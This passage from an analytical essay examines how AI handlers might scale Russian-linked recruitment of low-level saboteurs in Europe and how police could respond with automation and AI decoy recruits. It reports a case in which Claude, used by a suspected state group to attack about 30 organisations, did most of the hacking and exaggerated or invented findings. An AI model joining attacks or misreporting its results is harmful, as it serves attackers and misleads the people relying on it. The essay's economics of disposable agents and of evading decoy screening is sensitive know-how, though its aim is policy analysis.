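A backlog is much more damaging when data disappears over time. Suppose a police unit can finish 40 investigations a month. It can keep up with 30 new cases a month, but with 60 it falls behind by 20 each month. After six months, 120 cases are waiting, and a new one will wait three months. If the messaging company deletes its records after three months, the unit will start every later case without them. In practice, the unit would put the most urgent cases first and get more staff if it could, but the low-priority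 cases left waiting would probably include the photography and graffiti that many recruits start with.

### Why a state may accept exposure

A state that hires low-level agents has less reason than a normal spy service to avoid getting caught, because it loses little when the police arrest an agent. Replacing him may cost a few hundred euros and take some of a handler's time, and an AI handler would reduce the time needed.

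If the aim is to frighten people, a fire that newspapers blame on Moscow can be more effective than one they blame on bad wiring. Euractiv's *How money drives Russia's sabotage campaign in Europe* (2026), a commentary from RUSI, argues that the incidents may be small individually but together form a campaign to make it harder for Europe to support Ukraine.

Much of that burden comes from the response. Poland deployed 10,000 troops after the railway attacks of November 2025, even though the attacks hurt nobody. Foiled plots also burden investigators. In 2024, a Ukrainian working for Russian military intelligence dug up drone parts and corn cans full of explosives from a Lithuanian cemetery. The authorities stopped the plot, but a spokesman for Poland's security minister told AP that tracking down everyone involved took considerable resources.

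Olev-Aas said that draining investigators' resources is one of Moscow's key goals, and that this is why it uses people from several countries. The Kremlin denies any connection to the campaign. Even if Russia is responsible, European officials are inferring its goals from its actions. Foreigners who leave immediately are also harder to catch, so the extra work for police could be a welcome side effect rather than a goal.

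Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, made a related argument about AI and hacking in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China* (Uren, 2025). He was writing in November 2025, after Anthropic revealed that a group it believed to be Chinese and state-sponsored had used Claude to attack roughly 30 organisations. Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team suggested that one person with the system could do the work of about ten. But Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as when it claimed to have passwords that didn't work.

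Uren argued that this trade-off suits attackers who care less about being noticed and don't need a particular victim. If the AI ruins one break-in, they can try another company. The trade-off suits Western agencies less, because they tend to pursue specific, well-protected targets and may not get a second chance. He expected North Korea and China to adopt the method first and didn't mention Russia.

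The argument seems to carry over to minor sabotage. A handler who wants slogans on any public building in a city can tolerate an AI that loses half its recruits, while one who wants to destroy a particular factory might alert its guards with a single clumsy attempt. The comparison is weaker for the consequences of failure, because a hacker who fails from abroad usually leaves nobody for the police to question, while a failed arsonist may be arrested with the handler's messages on his phone. Even the Chinese hackers, who evidently accepted a lot of risk, had people approve the step from reconnaissance to attack and decide which data to steal.

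### What exposure costs the state

If McCallum is right, losing embassy officers has reduced Russia's capabilities. Poland also closed Russia's last consulate in the country in response to the railway attack. Britain acted against Iran too, after a wave of arson and sabotage against Jewish communities in the spring of 2026. It designated both Iran's Revolutionary Guards and the front group that claimed the attacks, which gave the authorities more power to disrupt and prosecute them.

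But such penalties can become less effective with repeated use. A government can run out of known spies to expel and consulates to close. Further sanctions are also less of a threat to a country that is already under many. Border closures might do more direct harm, because agents need to enter and leave the country, as the Polish railway attackers did.

Before a government can punish a foreign state for an attack, it also has to decide that the state was responsible. UA.News' *Attacks on Starlink and the Involvement of Criminal Elements* (2026) reports that German authorities can formally prove a link to the Kremlin in only some suspected cases of sabotage. If there were more small attacks, investigators would have less time to trace each one back through its intermediaries. But governments can assign blame without proof that would satisfy a court. Poland blamed Russian intelligence soon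 after the railway attack.

Some evidence suggests that Moscow takes political consequences into account. Three intelligence officials told AP that the campaign became noticeably calmer in late 2024 and early 2025, and that Moscow had probably paused it to win favour with the new Trump administration. It then resumed. According to UA.News, the International Institute for Strategic Studies found that incidents rose by 16 per cent over 12 months in 2025 and 2026, while arson and the use of explosive devices doubled. If both accounts are right, Russia will hold back when it has something to gain, but exposure hasn't persuaded it to stop.

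Exposure could have much worse consequences for a state if an attack killed many people. According to Reuters, McCallum said Russia was keeping its campaign below the threshold that would trigger a direct NATO response. Staying below that threshold gets harder as attacks multiply. If each fire has a 0.5 per cent chance of killing somebody, a network that sets 30 fires a year has a 14 per cent chance of causing at least one fatal fire. At 300 fires a year, the chance is 78 per cent. A state might accept any number of arrests but still limit the number of fires, in which case AI handlers could still expand the less dangerous work.

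### Whether defenders can automate too

Investigators can use software for part of the extra work. If 1,000 reports to Ukraine's chatbot concern only 50 recruiters' accounts, a simple program can sort them into 50 files. A language model could also match reports that describe the same offer in different words or languages. Mulligan says that security services used to find searching huge amounts of mostly innocent data labour-intensive, if not impossible, and that AI can now do it quickly and automatically.

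Police investigations are also limited by staff time, however, because somebody still has to request records, question suspects and prepare a case for court after software has sorted the reports. Automating the sorting would let a unit handle twice as many cases if sorting takes half of its time, but only about 11 per cent more if it takes a tenth. The investigation that ended in Italy, for example, probably required far more of this later work than sorting.

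A hostile service could also use AI to send false reports. Mulligan imagines a country that hides its valuable phone calls among ten times as many deepfake calls, which would make listening in useless or worse. The same tactic used on a reporting line would mix 1,000 genuine reports with 10,000 fake ones. Mulligan proposes using a human source who knows which calls are real. For a reporting line, the nearest equivalent may be the Ukrainian officers who visit schools and give students their phone numbers, because an officer can more easily trust a report from a student he has met.

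Removing advertisements and reposting them are both easy to automate. When 20 million can appear in a year, deleting a few thousand won't make much difference. It should be more effective to remove something that many advertisements depend on and that takes work to rebuild, such as the account applicants are told to contact.

Two examples from online fraud, both in Uren's newsletter, show how much disruption can achieve. In November 2025, Google sued 25 unnamed people behind Lighthouse, a kit for sending fraudulent text messages that Google said had more than a million victims in 120 countries. The next day, Google announced that the operation had shut down, and other researchers confirmed that its web domains and Telegram channels had disappeared. But two criminal hacking tools that police had disrupted earlier, DanaBot and Lumma Stealer, had just come back. Uren concludes that police operations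 can suppress a business this profitable but can't end it. A state could be at least as persistent, since it doesn't need its sabotage to make a profit.

### What decoys would do to a network

Police could also plant AI-generated recruits, as Christopher Nehring proposes. Invented people already get through to recruiters, as OCCRP's fictional Estonian did. In the romance-scam trial, volunteers trusted an AI that chatted with them for a week. This suggests that an AI could play the recruit in a text conversation, although a recruiter has more reason to be suspicious. Squire's simulated scam conversations cost about 1.5 cents each, and at that rate 10,000 short conversations would cost about $150.

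Decoys waste human handlers' time. Suppose handlers have time for 400 people, and 400 real recruits apply. If police add 1,600 decoys that the handlers can't tell from real recruits, four out of five applicants are fake, and the handlers deal with only 80 real recruits on average.

An AI handler can talk to all 2,000 applicants, and at Squire's price, talking to the 1,600 decoys costs the network about $24. But the network still has to decide whom to trust with a task. If officers can approve only 30 tasks a week and four-fifths go to decoys, six reach real applicants.

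| Invented scenario | Real recruits in conversation | Tasks approved per week | Approved tasks that go to real recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human handlers, no decoys | 400 | 30 | 30 |
| Human handlers, 1,600 decoys | 80 | 30 | 6 |
| AI handlers, 1,600 decoys | 400 | 30 | 6 |

In this example, AI handlers restore all the conversations that the decoys disrupted but add no real tasks. If the network pays each recruit 100 euros in advance, the 24 decoys approved each week also cost it 2,400 euros. A state can easily afford that, but every payment needs a working payment route and gives the police another transaction to trace.

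The network would try to screen out the decoys. Its AI could look for signs of a fake applicant, much as Mulligan's "AI officer" would with walk-ins. A trial task would work better, because software can't walk through a forest or spray-paint a wall. Police could fake video of the task, but a convincing fake might require an officer at the scene, and police can't commit real crimes to make their decoys believable.

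Screening would restore only part of the output. If a trial task eliminates nine out of ten decoys but also deters half of the real recruits, 160 decoys and 200 real recruits remain, so about 17 of the 30 approved tasks go to real recruits instead of six. If all 1,600 decoys and the 200 remaining recruits send in a trial video, a network that can check 50 a week needs 36 weeks to check them all. Software could speed up the checking if it could recognise the fakes.

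Decoys would also create work for the police. When investigators seize a recruiter's account, they may find that many of its contacts are decoys run by another police force, a foreign service or a journalist. Agencies would have to tell one another which applicants they had invented, or each would waste time investigating the others' decoys. The joint investigation teams that prosecutors in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have set up would be well suited to sharing this information, but an agency may not want to reveal its decoys to many others.

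Decoy applicants would be least effective against the crudest operations. A recruiter who lets applicants choose their own targets, approves everything and pays only after a fire is reported in the news loses almost nothing to a fake applicant. A network planning a parcel bomb has to choose someone, pay for his travel and give him a device, so a single decoy among its candidates could ruin the plot.
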